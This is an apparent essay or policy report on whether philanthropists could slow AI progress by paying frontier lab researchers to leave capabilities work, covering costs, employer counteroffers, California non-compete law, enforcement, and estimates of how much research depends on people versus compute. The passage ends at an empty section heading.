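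A programme that appealed mainly to conscience and worry about AI might attract better researchers than one that appealed mainly to money. According to thezvi, far more than 4% of the biggest names signed the letter. The funder can also choose whom to approach instead of advertising, and turn away anyone who has already handed in their notice, but this wouldn't exclude people who plan to leave and haven't said so.

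### Measuring it, as with trees

Economists have measured how much people changed their behaviour when another programme paid them not to do something. In *Cash for Carbon*, Jayachandran and colleagues (2017) ran a trial in 121 villages in western Uganda, where landowners were steadily clearing their forests. For two years, owners in 60 villages chosen by lottery could receive 70,000 Ugandan shillings (about $28) a year for each hectare of forest they left standing. Roughly a third of those eligible signed up. Satellite images showed that tree cover fell by 4.2% in the villages with the offer and by 9.1% in the others.

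Without the other villages for comparison, a funder would have seen nearly 96% of the trees still standing and might have taken credit for all of them. About 91% would have stood anyway, so the payments saved about five trees in every hundred. The programme was still good value. The study's researchers valued the delay in carbon emissions at 2.4 times what it cost, and they found no sign that owners had cleared land nearby instead. But a funder paying $28 a hectare can afford to pay for a lot of trees that nobody was going to cut down, while a funder paying $4 million per AI researcher can't afford to pay many who would have left anyway.

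A buyout could copy the lottery cheaply, because tracking the applicants who lose costs almost nothing. If 200 suitable people apply for 100 places, the funder draws the winners at random, pays them, and tracks the other 100. If half of the losers have left capabilities research two years later, about half of the payments went to people who would have left anyway.

Researchers who weren't selected for payment might stay in their jobs longer than they had planned, hoping to be selected in the next round, which would make the payments look more effective than they are. Research is also harder to monitor than forests, which satellites can observe. Someone paid to leave could still help fix a friend's training run in the evenings without being noticed.

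### A bill for a hundred researchers

The table shows the cost of paying a hundred people to stay away for two years, at three levels of pay. The average row uses OpenAI's stock pay plus about $500,000 a year in salary and benefits. The senior row uses a $1 million salary and the $25 million in unvested equity that Anthropic's staff held on average. The star row uses Meta's reported $250 million over four years. The last column shows the cost if the employer responds with a retention bonus as large as the funder's offer and the funder has to double that offer to match.

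| Level of pay | Each, for two years | 100 researchers | If the employer matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $4 million | $400 million | $800 million |
| Senior | $27 million | $2.7 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Star | $125 million | $12.5 billion | $25 billion |

These costs cover only lost pay and shares, not status, enjoyment or fear. Someone who is very worried would accept less, and someone who loves the job would want more. A realistic programme would also include researchers at different levels. Eighty average researchers, eighteen senior ones and two stars would cost about $1.06 billion before any matching, with nearly a quarter of that going to the two stars.

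There is no reliable current total for AI safety philanthropy. It was probably between $100 million and $200 million a year in 2023 and 2024, much of it from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and it has very likely grown since. Even the cheapest version of the buyout would cost as much as donors gave the whole field in two to four years at the 2023-24 rate, including the money for the salaries of the safety researchers whom the delay is supposed to help.

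Much more money may be coming, most of it from Anthropic. Each of its seven founders holds 230 to 240 million shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026), and has pledged 80% of them to philanthropy. The pledges are worth about $110 billion at $83 a share, but they are not legally binding. The company also matches shares that employees donate, at three to one for those who joined before 17 May 2024. A donor with this much money could easily fund a hundred average buyouts. But they would be selling Anthropic shares to pay people to stop improving Anthropic's models, and paying only rivals' researchers would look terrible.

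### When the employer answers

The labs could afford to match all of this. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi, and its share sale has since raised another $81.3 billion. In the third quarter it took in $16.8 billion with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies costs of about $15 billion, or some $160 million a day. A buyout at average pay would cost as much as Anthropic spends in two and a half days, and one at senior pay would cost as much as it spends in a little over two weeks.

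Some employers raise pay when somebody bids for their staff. In late 2025 a large Chinese technology company offered triple salaries to engineers at leading AI start-ups, and the start-ups had to raise pay to around 10 million yuan ($1.39 million) to keep people, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to Anthropic staff in 2025, saying it would be unfair to pay someone ten times more than an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg had happened to pick them. Anthropic still kept most of its people, but it could offer them its mission and a rising share price. A lab may need to pay a larger bonus to keep a researcher who has lost faith in the mission, because the bonus has to outweigh her moral objections as well as the funder's offer.

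A lab would not match every offer, and its choices would make adverse selection worse. It would make a counteroffer to an engineer who can rescue a failing training run and let the others leave. The funder would then succeed mostly with researchers the lab thought were worth less than the offer.

Matching the offers could be expensive for the lab, because employees who didn't get a bonus might complain that this was unfair. If Anthropic gave $4 million to everyone who might otherwise complain, possibly all 5,300 employees, it would spend $21 billion to counter a $400 million programme. A funder might welcome that expense, but Anthropic has the money, and if the bonuses worked, all hundred researchers would stay.

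## Contracts, verification and the law

If the lab lets the researcher go and she takes the funder's money, the funder then needs her to stay away for two years. A court in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, would probably not enforce that promise, so the funder has to pay her in a way that gives her a reason to keep it.

### What she agrees not to do

Whether a project counts as capabilities research depends on its effect, which a researcher may not know until years later, so a contract needs a test she can apply before accepting the project.

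The easiest way to define a breach is with a list of employers. If a researcher who was paid to leave takes a job at any of twenty named companies, she has broken the agreement, and anyone can check. But the list would miss a start-up founded next month. A list of banned tasks, such as pretraining or writing software that speeds up training, would cover the start-up, but it would also cover a lot of university work. A sensible contract would probably use both lists and add a small panel that answers within two weeks when she asks about a particular project. If the panel approves the project, she keeps her money even if the work later turns out to help the labs.

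Safety work would be the hardest for the panel to judge, because it can also advance capabilities. The panel might well have approved research on learning from human feedback, which then made ChatGPT possible. Open-source work is also hard to judge. If Ilse spends an evening fixing a flaw in a free software library and every lab's training runs become 3% faster, she may have undone much of the slowdown the funder paid for, even though nobody employed her or paid her for the work. The contract should probably rule out contributions to training software, even though that would also stop a lot of harmless tinkering.

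### California's rule

With a few exceptions, section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids "every contract" that stops a person from pursuing a lawful occupation or business. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600* has the full text.

Even a very small restraint can be void in California. Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, had promised that for 18 months after leaving he would not work for clients he had recently served there, though he could work for anyone else. Federal courts had allowed narrow restraints like this one, but in 2008 the California Supreme Court decided that those courts had misread the statute, according to GMSR's *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP (2008) 44 Cal.4th 937*, a summary by the law firm that represented Edwards. Since 2024, section 16600 has expressly required courts to follow *Edwards*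 and read the ban broadly. Having Ilse sign in New York wouldn't help, because a void contract is unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed", under the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*.

That much of the law is settled for employers, but a funder is not Ilse's employer. There seems to be no reported case of a charity paying someone to leave her trade, so what follows is inference.

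The wording favours Ilse, since "every contract" is not limited to contracts with employers. Trellis' *Covenants Not to Compete in California* explains that a federal appeals court relied on those words in *Golden* in 2015, when it held that section 16600 is not confined to non-compete agreements between workers and employers. The case concerned a doctor whose settlement with his former company barred him from any facility it managed or staffed. CalChamber's *Noncompetition Agreements Generally Prohibited* reports that the appeals court sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether this was a substantial restraint on his practice. In 2018 the appeals court held that it was. Like Ilse, the doctor had accepted a restriction in a deal that paid him, though his deal was with a former employer.

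The funder's best authority is *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), in which the California Supreme Court settled a long dispute by holding that *Edwards* does not void every commercial restraint. For deals between businesses, judges weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. That test would suit a funder, because the absence of a hundred researchers from a field of 20,000 barely affects competition. But Ilse is a person giving up her occupation, so her position is much closer to Edwards's than to a drug company's. A funder should assume that no Californian judge would order her to stay out of the field, or make her pay damages if she returned.

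The funder also can't ask the labs to enforce the promise. Creteguard fired Rosemary Silguero after her previous employer wrote to say that she had signed a non-compete, even though Creteguard believed such clauses were unenforceable. In *Silguero v. Creteguard, Inc., 187 Cal. App. 4th 60 (2010)*, a California appeals court held that honouring the clause violated public policy (Oncidi, 2010). A lab that turned Ilse away because of her deal with the funder would be taking a similar risk. The funder might also be taking a risk if it wrote to the lab, because under *Edwards* an employer's use of an unenforceable non-compete can lead to a claim for damages, as Proskauer's *Noncompetes Are D.O.A. In Calif* (2008) notes.

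Justia's *2005 California Business and Professions Code Sections 16600-16607* (2005) sets out an exception for people who sell a business. A start-up founder who sells all her shares can validly promise the buyer not to compete. Under section 16601, however, the promise lasts only while the buyer carries on a similar business in the area, so a funder who buys an AI start-up and closes it would probably free its founder to start another.

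### Paying when the promise is void

The simplest deal is a lump sum of $4 million on signing. If the promise is void, Ilse can take the money and return to work the following Monday. The funder could add a repayment clause, but this is probably void too. In 1999 a federal court let IBM recover stock-option gains from a former employee who had joined a competitor, according to Cooley's *Non-Competes-Stock Option Forfeitures*. But that agreement was a narrow restraint, and *Edwards* later rejected the exception for narrow restraints.

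Monthly payments are safer because the funder doesn't have to recover anything. It pays about $167,000 a month and stops when the researcher goes back. The obstacle is an older case, *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley Corp., 62 Cal.2d 239*. Michael Muggill left his employer in July 1960, after qualifying for its pension, and joined a competitor in October. By December the company's retirement committee had acted to end his pension, according to Chief Justice Traynor's opinion. The California Supreme Court held that section 16600 also invalidates terms "imposing a penalty" on an employee who joins a competitor (text from FindLaw).

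Ilse could call the loss of her remaining payments a penalty and sue for them. The funder would answer that Muggill had already earned his pension, whereas Ilse, if she goes back to work in February, has not earned the payment for March. That is a decent answer, but a court might not accept it. The funder could avoid the dispute by promising only one month's payment at a time and renewing at its discretion. Ilse would then have nothing to sue for, but she would be giving up millions in shares for one guaranteed payment, and few people would sign such a contract.

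Escrow deals with that worry. A neutral agent holds the whole $4 million and releases it in instalments, so the payments continue even if the funder changes its mind or goes bankrupt halfway through, as FTX did. Escrow gives the funder much less protection. If the funder and Ilse disagree about whether she has gone back, the agent will normally keep the money until a court or arbitrator decides, and she can raise section 16600 in those proceedings.

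The strongest arrangement in California is probably to employ Ilse. Section 16600 doesn't remove the duties that employees owe while employed, as SHRM points out, and a California appeals court confirmed in 2020 that an employer can forbid staff from competing with it while they work there. So a non-profit could hire her for two years, forbid outside AI work, and stop her salary if she resigned. She could still resign at any time, so the funder would be relying on the salary to keep her there.

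If a funder employs the researcher, section 16608, a "stay-or-pay" statute new in 2026, limits contract terms that would make her repay money when she leaves (Vaquill, 2026). An employer can still recover part of a signing bonus if she quits within two years, provided that she could have chosen to receive the bonus at the end of the retention period instead and that several other conditions are met. A funder could use that exception only if the job were real. If she had no work to do, a court might treat the arrangement as an ordinary payment not to work.

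### Google DeepMind's paid year off

The closest existing arrangement to a buyout is at Google DeepMind in London. Some staff there have contracts that stop them from joining a rival for up to a year after they leave, and Google pays them during that time, according to heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, which relays a Business Insider report. Fortune (2025) reports that the restrictions last six to 12 months. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote in 2025 that staff contacted him every week in despair about how to get out of these terms. Google said it used the terms selectively.

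The terms delay moves but don't stop people from leaving. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for DeepMind's work on proteins, announced in June 2026 that he was going to Anthropic. *Google poised to lose two more senior AI researchers to Anthropic*, by Love, Mascarenhas and Metz, cites a person familiar with the matter who said he would probably not start until 2027. The article also cites a 2025 analysis by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, which found that DeepMind engineers were nearly 11 times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic engineers were to leave for DeepMind.

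For commercial reasons, Google wants a researcher's knowledge of its next model to be out of date by the time she reaches a competitor, and six months or a year may be enough for that. It doesn't object to her doing capabilities research afterwards, or doing it for Google until she resigns. Still, someone on leave isn't training anybody's models. If a hundred people a year left for rivals and waited nine months each, Google would be taking 75 researcher-years out of the field annually as a side effect. People who stay at DeepMind to avoid the wait would offset some of that loss.

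Google's price is also a misleading guide to what a funder would pay. Google can keep a researcher from working for a competitor for a year for roughly a year's pay because she agreed to the terms when she took the job, before she had an offer from Anthropic to compare them with. A funder would be negotiating with someone who already has the job, the shares and the offers, and would have to pay enough to make her willing to give them up.

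English courts enforce non-competes that protect a legitimate interest and go no further than reasonably necessary. Google can point to its trade secrets. A charity that wants slower AI progress has no secrets or customers to protect, so a judge would have to decide whether the public interest was enough. There is no obvious precedent, and a clause that works for Google may not work for a charity. German law requires employers to pay workers at least half their former pay for a binding non-compete, which can last at most two years. A buyout at that rate would be cheap, but the rule is for employers, not outside funders.

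### Contracts that people obey anyway

A contract term can change what people do even if no court would enforce it. One example is the OpenAI exit agreements disputed in 2024. Departing staff had to promise not to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret, or risk losing shares they had already earned. According to thezvi's *OpenAI*, Daniel Kokotajlo refused and gave up shares that made up 85% of his family's net worth. Many others presumably signed. After the terms became public, Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised to fix them, and within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

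OpenAI could keep people quiet without going to court because it controlled their shares. It backed down when the terms became embarrassing. A funder with $4 million in escrow would have the same kind of control and would be at least as easy to embarrass. Any buyout contract should therefore let the researcher criticise anyone, including the funder, without losing a payment.

Google is now having a similar argument. Some DeepMind staff in Britain found that their contracts ban them for life from criticising the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*. Google removed the lifelong term from new hires' contracts in autumn 2026, and an executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who leave, but existing contracts did not change. One employee doubted that the ban was enforceable but still expected it to silence colleagues.

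A funder could write a non-compete that it knew to be void and count on Ilse to believe it, or to keep her word regardless. Since 2024, California has barred employers from putting such clauses in employment contracts. It is less clear whether the ban covers a funder that isn't an employer, but the tactic would still be a shabby way to treat someone the funder was asking to act on her conscience. It would be more honest to tell her that she can go back whenever she likes and that the payments will then stop.

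### Catching a breach

A new job at a frontier lab is easy to spot, because people announce it and former colleagues gossip. Published papers and open-source code are also easy to find, though the panel may struggle to decide whether they break the contract. Secret consulting would clearly break the contract but is hard to detect.

The funder could ask for tax returns, a list of shareholdings and a signed statement every quarter. Tax returns would show consulting fees but not the evenings Ilse spends helping a friend for nothing, and shares in his start-up might not produce any income to report for years. The funder could also pay for tips or interview her about how she spends her time, but the more it intrudes, the more it will have to pay people to accept the offer.

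The chance of detection needed to deter Ilse from consulting in secret depends on how much she still has to lose. Suppose she could earn $50,000 a month by consulting, and would lose all her remaining payments if the funder caught her. With 23 payments of $167,000 left, she would be risking $3.8 million, so even a 1.3% monthly chance of being caught would make consulting not worth the risk. With one payment left, the chance would have to be 30%.

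The funder can fix this by holding back half the money until the end, so that the researcher gets about $83,000 a month and $2 million on the last day. With one monthly payment left, she would still be risking nearly $2.1 million, and a 2.4% chance of being caught would be enough to deter her. This arrangement is the best for deterring secret work, but a large final payment also looks more like Muggill's pension, so a Californian court might award it to her even if she had gone back to capabilities research.

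### Poaching, boycotts and charity money

Persuading people to quit is mostly legal. Most American lab employees can leave at any time, and in California a company that sues someone for luring an employee away has to show that the recruiter did something independently wrongful. Bribing the employee to copy files would count, and using a senior insider as a recruiter might. In 1966 the Supreme Court of California held the president of a publishing company liable for breaching his duty to it. He had secretly signed with a competitor and, before resigning, used half-truths and confidential information to help it recruit his staff. A funder should recruit through people who have already left, and check what they promised their old employer about hiring away its staff.

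Antitrust law matters more if researchers leave together. In 1990 the US Supreme Court held that self-employed lawyers in Washington, D.C. had violated it by jointly refusing to represent poor defendants until their fees rose. Lab researchers are employees, and federal law generally protects employees who strike over pay or conditions. A strike to slow down a technology is less familiar, but the researchers would probably be at greater risk of losing their jobs than of facing an antitrust suit. But if the labs agreed among themselves not to rehire people who had taken the money, the agreement would resemble the pacts not to recruit each other's engineers that led Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe to pay $415 million to settle a class action. Payments from one lab's shareholders to stop researchers at a rival from working would also invite legal challenges.

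A buyout is also legally difficult for an American charity, which can pay individuals to serve its charitable purpose only if any private benefit is incidental. Paying a rich engineer $4 million not to work is hard to describe as incidental. The charity would have to persuade the tax authorities that delaying AI benefits the public and that it had paid no more than it needed to, and nobody seems to have tested either claim. Paying the engineer to do a research job would fit the rules much better.

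Private foundations generally need advance approval of their procedures before they give individuals grants for study or research. Donor-advised funds, the charitable accounts in which many technology workers keep their donations, face a tax on any grant to an individual, so the money would have to go through another charity. A billionaire paying with personal money avoids these restrictions but gets no tax deduction.

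### Visas

Immigration law could rule out many of the people a funder most wants. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States studied elsewhere, mostly in China and India. Some now have citizenship or permanent residence. The rest generally depend on an employer for their right to stay, and those on H-1B visas would have 60 days after leaving the lab to find a new sponsor.

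The new sponsor has to give the worker a real, skilled job. A non-profit could hire her to do safety research, and usually wouldn't have to enter her in the annual visa lottery. Changing employer might still force her to repeat part of a permanent residence application she started years ago. She could therefore move to a job in safety research, but she couldn't take two years off work unless she was willing to leave the country.

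## How far AI progress depends on its researchers

Suppose a hundred researchers keep to their contracts and do no capabilities research for two years, and nobody replaces them. If there are ten thousand capabilities researchers, as guessed earlier, the field would lose 1% of its research labour during that time. Progress would slow by less than 1%, because it also depends on chips, and because other people would make some of the missing discoveries anyway.

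### A rough elasticity

One way to estimate the labour elasticity of progress is to multiply three numbers.

1. The share of progress that comes from better methods. The rest comes from training models on more chips, which a lab can do without many more researchers.
2. The return to extra researchers working in parallel. People duplicate each other's work, so 1% fewer researchers means less than 1% less research.
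3. Labour's share of research. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and the more a lab's results depend on compute, the less they depend on people.

If the elasticity is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.175, losing 1% of researchers would slow progress by 0.175%.

A reasonable guess is that better methods account for half of AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the main estimates. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and better methods have cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by about two-thirds a year. On a logarithmic scale, that makes methods responsible for about 42% of progress. A newer estimate, which also covers post-training, is that methods improve tenfold a year, which would raise their share to about 60%.

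However, some of the gain attributed to better methods may come from more compute. One of the studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that methods improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones, so new ideas might help a lab less if it stopped buying chips. Researchers also affect compute indirectly, because better models bring in the revenue and investment that pay for chips.

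The return to adding researchers who work in parallel is less certain. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a factory that doubles all its inputs can make twice as many goods, but two research teams that write the same paper produce little more than one team would. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use an exponent of 0.7 for a company that grows from 800 to 4,000 researchers, so five times the staff do about three times the research. Between 4,000 and 200,000 researchers, they use 0.3. Both exponents are assumptions rather than measurements. The exponent for the whole field could be lower than 0.7, because rival labs keep secrets and probably discover many of the same things separately.

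### Reading labour's share off the budget

A lab that could make faster progress by spending less on chips and more on people would presumably do so until an extra dollar bought the same progress either way. At that point, if salaries are 30% of research spending, 1% more labour adds 0.3% to research. Economists often use this reasoning because budgets are much easier to observe than discoveries.

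In most research, people are the main cost. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites American figures showing that labour makes up about 70% of R&D spending. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, use 80%, which they took from the payrolls of US research organisations. Their model helps explain why the number of AI papers and patents doubled only every ten years while computing resources doubled every two. But the 80% figure is for research in general, and for AI it probably fits the decades when researchers were professors using workstations.

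At frontier labs, labour's share is much lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, and that share has probably fallen since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Its staff cost $1.7 billion that quarter, about 15% of the combined total. Some of those staff and most of that compute were probably used to serve customers rather than for research. If 70% of the pay and a third of the compute went on research, labour's share of research spending would be about 26%.

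There are two reasons to think 26% is too low. First, the staff bill understates what the researchers' shares are now worth. Second, labs may be unable to hire all the good people they want. Greenblatt and Lifland think AI companies effectively can't pay more to get much better employees. If so, an extra excellent researcher is worth more to a lab than she costs, and the budget understates what the lab would lose without her.

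Even so, a labour share of 0.5 looks high. At 0.3 the elasticity is about 0.1, and at 0.15 it is about 0.05. So an elasticity of 0.175 is closer to the top of the plausible range than the middle, at least for researchers of average ability.

### Substitutes and complements

Labour's share is a good guide to small changes. If half the field walked out, the effect would also depend on how well labs could use chips to make up for missing people. Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

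F = [(1 − s)K^ρ + sL^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the total research input, K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour. All three equal 1 before anybody leaves. s is labour's share, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^(1 − s) × L^s.

If σ is above 1, people and chips are substitutes. A lab that has lost Ilse can try forty settings instead of having her work out which three are worth trying. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and each is much less useful without the other. A lab with plenty of chips and few researchers would run experiments that nobody had thought through.

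The table shows how much research input the field would lose if labour's share is 0.3 and compute stays the same.

| Researchers lost | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| 50% | 17% | 19% | 23% | 43% |
| 90% | 37% | 50% | 73% | 89% |

For a 10% cut in researchers, the elasticity of substitution (σ) hardly matters unless it is very close to zero. A funder who wants to pay a few hundred people to leave should therefore focus on labour's share and mostly ignore the debate over substitution. σ matters much more for a walkout, which would remove a larger share of researchers.

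When σ is zero, research needs people and chips in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs drivers and cars. Losing 10% of the drivers reduces journeys by 10% if every driver had a car, but has no effect if at least that many drivers were already waiting for cars.

### What the labs' choices reveal

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers. The more easily compute can replace researchers, the more the labs should have responded by buying compute instead of hiring.

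Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from a commercial database and compute prices from the rental rates for chips. Pay came from company accounts where these existed, and from job advertisements and salary websites elsewhere. The labs did not publish how much compute they used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

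Their baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes people and compute strong substitutes. They then counted experiments instead of computing power. Testing whether an idea will work in a very large model may require a fairly large one, and these tests get more expensive as the best models grow. On this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than pay, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that people and experiments are perfect complements.

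It is hard to choose between these results. Estimates using only DeepMind, which had the best pay data, were 2.30 and −0.01. A different way of pricing compute reduced the baseline estimate to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes.

The near-zero result also depends partly on the assumption about research compute. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of large experiments a lab can afford never changes in the data, even when prices do. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper with Cunningham, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

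Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lab could give its teams random amounts of labour and compute and see what they achieve, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. No lab appears to have published such answers.

Most of the researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint on their work was how long experiments take to run. That suggests losing a few colleagues might not slow them much. But they may underestimate how much colleagues matter, because they notice a queue for chips every day and are less likely to notice the absence of someone who would have told them an experiment wasn't worth running.

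### A year's work in a week

In a 2025 thought experiment, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine two AI companies trying to improve their methods. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and engineers, 10 million high-end chips and a year. SlowCorp has only a week and 800 people, none better than today's median, but it has 500 million chips, so both companies get the same total amount of computing.

They guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp did in its week. They are mainly interested in the opposite change, so they also imagine a third company, AutomatedCorp, with 200,000 AI researchers as good as the best humans and working fifty times as fast. They argue that if SlowCorp's shortage of labour would be so damaging, AutomatedCorp's abundance should help about as much. Their best guess is a twentyfold speed-up.

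The useful comparison for a buyout is with SlowCorp, which has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's time and a fifth of its people, and so 1/250 of its working hours. If SlowCorp makes a tenth of the progress, the labour elasticity of progress in methods is about 0.4. Multiplying by 0.5, for the share of overall progress that comes from methods, gives about 0.2, slightly above the earlier example. However, some of the imagined loss of progress comes from SlowCorp's weaker staff, and the figure of a tenth is a guess.

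Greenblatt and Lifland also consider whether today's labs are a special case. If labs have struck the right balance between people and chips, cutting labour would hurt more than adding it would help. Similarly, a farmer with the right balance of land and water would lose much of his wheat if he lost most of his water, but would gain little from a hundred times as much. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because the compute available for research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without becoming useless.

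A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* replied that the number of experiments on models close in size to the best ones had not grown nearly as much. The commenter doubted that researchers could have invented reasoning models if they had only been able to experiment on models the size of GPT-2, from 2019, because models that small are too weak to show whether the idea works. The post's author suggested that labs could aim for smaller models and run many experiments close to that size. Both could be right if only some discoveries need a large model.

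### Do a few people matter most?

So far, all researchers have counted equally. On LessWrong, Terence Coelho asked a question more useful to a funder: if you knew who the best researchers were, how many of them would have to quit to halve the pace of frontier AI over the next year, even if hiring to replace them began immediately? In *Vim vs. VSCode*, Coelho also asked whether it was reasonable to assume that a fifth of the researchers do four-fifths of the work.

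If that pattern holds at every level, so that the best fifth of the top fifth do four-fifths of that group's work, and so on, the best 100 of 10,000 researchers would do about 53% of the work. Removing them would roughly halve research labour and, with a labour share of 0.3 and σ of 1, reduce research input by 19%. After allowing for duplicated effort and for progress that comes from more chips, AI progress would slow by about 7%, compared with about 0.1% if 100 average researchers left.

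The real difference is almost certainly smaller than seventyfold. Someone who leads a pretraining team gets credit for work that her deputy might do nearly as well, and a funder can't identify the best hundred researchers as easily as their managers can. But even a much smaller difference could be enough to make who is paid to leave matter more than how many.

Studies of other sciences suggest that losing a leading researcher does lasting damage, at least to that person's collaborators. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues examined 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. Their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and stayed down. In a later study of 452 deaths, Azoulay and other colleagues found that the dead scientists' collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published about 8% more. The outsiders' papers were also unusually likely to become highly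 cited.

Something similar could happen in a lab if a famous researcher has been directing most of the chips to her favourite approach. Her departure would hurt her team, but it might let somebody with a better idea try it.

Fabian Waldinger compared how losing scientists and losing facilities affected university departments. The Nazis dismissed many scientists from German and Austrian universities, mostly because they were Jewish, and Allied bombing later destroyed university buildings and laboratories. Waldinger found that a 10% loss of scientists reduced a department's output about four times as much as a 10% loss of facilities. Bombed departments recovered, but the effects of losing scientists lasted for decades.

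Waldinger's finding supports buying out people over most other ways of slowing research, but it is a poor estimate for AI. He measured the output of departments, and many of the dismissed scientists continued their work in Britain or America, so science lost less than their universities did. Chemistry departments in 1940 also spent a much smaller share of their budgets on equipment than modern AI labs do.

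### Know-how that nobody has written down

Losing researchers may do lasting damage because they know things that nobody has written down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded using only published descriptions. They needed to talk to or visit someone who had already built a working one.

Large training runs seem to depend on this sort of experience too. In 2022 Meta published the logbook for a language model it had trained on about a thousand chips. Over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, and staff changed settings when the model stopped learning properly. People who have handled such problems several times are very valuable on a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2025, press estimates of how many people had the rarest skills ranged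 from a few dozen to about a thousand.

The lower estimates are encouraging for a funder but hard to check, and researchers have a reason to claim that talent is scarce when negotiating pay. Know-how also spreads between labs, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists gossip, job moves and attempts to reconstruct a rival's work from public information as ways this happens. It suggests that a lab may even catch up faster simply because it knows another has succeeded, as runners did after the first four-minute mile.

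Paying an expert to stay away for two years would stop her from taking what she knows to a rival. The colleagues she trained would still know what she taught them, though, and Meta's logbook shows that a lab can write down some of what they know. If only thirty people in the world can rescue a failing run, buying out ten of them would matter a great deal until others learned how, perhaps by working through a few more failing runs.

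### When AI does the research

This assumes that people do the research, which is becoming less true. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced a chart of what OpenAI's researchers spend on coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs on their own. The median researcher spent almost nothing in February 2026 and about $600 a day by late August. Over 250 working days, that would be $150,000 a year, less than a tenth of what OpenAI pays its average employee.

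Cunningham and colleagues report similar trends in other company figures. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compared research decisions made by people with those made by the company's models. Mythos Preview did better than the people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

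These figures come from companies that sell coding agents. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, but Cunningham and colleagues think that is very likely too high. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, between February and April. It asked how much more value they created with AI rather than how much faster they worked, since people may use the time they save to build things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. Their answers suggested that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which is still a large gain if they were right.

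Over time, automation could make the remaining researchers either much less important or much more so.

### People become dispensable

If AI systems can do everything a researcher does, total research labour is the number of people plus the equivalent number of AI workers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and the paper gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that future expert systems will cost about as much to run as today's models, and that OpenAI uses all its compute for research instead of serving customers.

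If there were 2 million AI researchers, 10,000 people would be 0.5% of the workforce. Buying out a hundred would cut total research labour by 0.005%, too little to have a noticeable effect on any training run.

Chips might still limit how fast these AI researchers could work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines two constraints. A fixed supply of compute limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months. The paper concludes that both would slow progress but that labs might find ways around them, for example by making experiments more efficient. If chips became the only constraint, progress would be slower, but labs could still do without the remaining people.

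### People become the bottleneck

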